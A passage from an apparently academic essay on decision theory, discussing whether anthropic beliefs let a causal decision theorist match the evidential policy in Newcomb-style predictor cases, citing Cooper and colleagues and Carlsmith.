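The third policy is the best available and the second is the worst. A causal theorist who expects to follow the worst one finds no reason to leave it, because the test measures only the effect of small departures. She would have to compare the three policies from the earlier standpoint to know which to adopt, and the new beliefs were meant to make that comparison unnecessary.

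The method has limits even as a way of permitting the best policy. It requires the copies and predictions to randomise independently whenever they act, and it can fail if the dependence is discontinuous, as it would be with a predictor who filled the box only for people certain to one-box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some discontinuous cases no acceptable beliefs permit the best policy. They call beliefs acceptable, roughly, if an agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise. The policy they aim to match is the one EDT would choose in advance, so a causal theorist who thinks she cannot influence a prediction made before her birth has no reason to want the match.

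A further question is whether she should hold these beliefs at all. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes Carlsmith, who is surprised that people writing about such cases adjust their theory of knowledge to bet a certain way when they could just bet that way. Cooper and colleagues don't let the beliefs depend on what the agent wants, which removes one reason for suspicion, but the beliefs do depend on what happens to be correlated with her choice. If the predictor really simulates her, she has an ordinary causal reason to one-box, because she may be filling the box. If the predictor is the long-dead great-grandfather in Carlsmith's example, she has to give some probability to being a thought in his head, because otherwise CDT recommends taking the $1,000.
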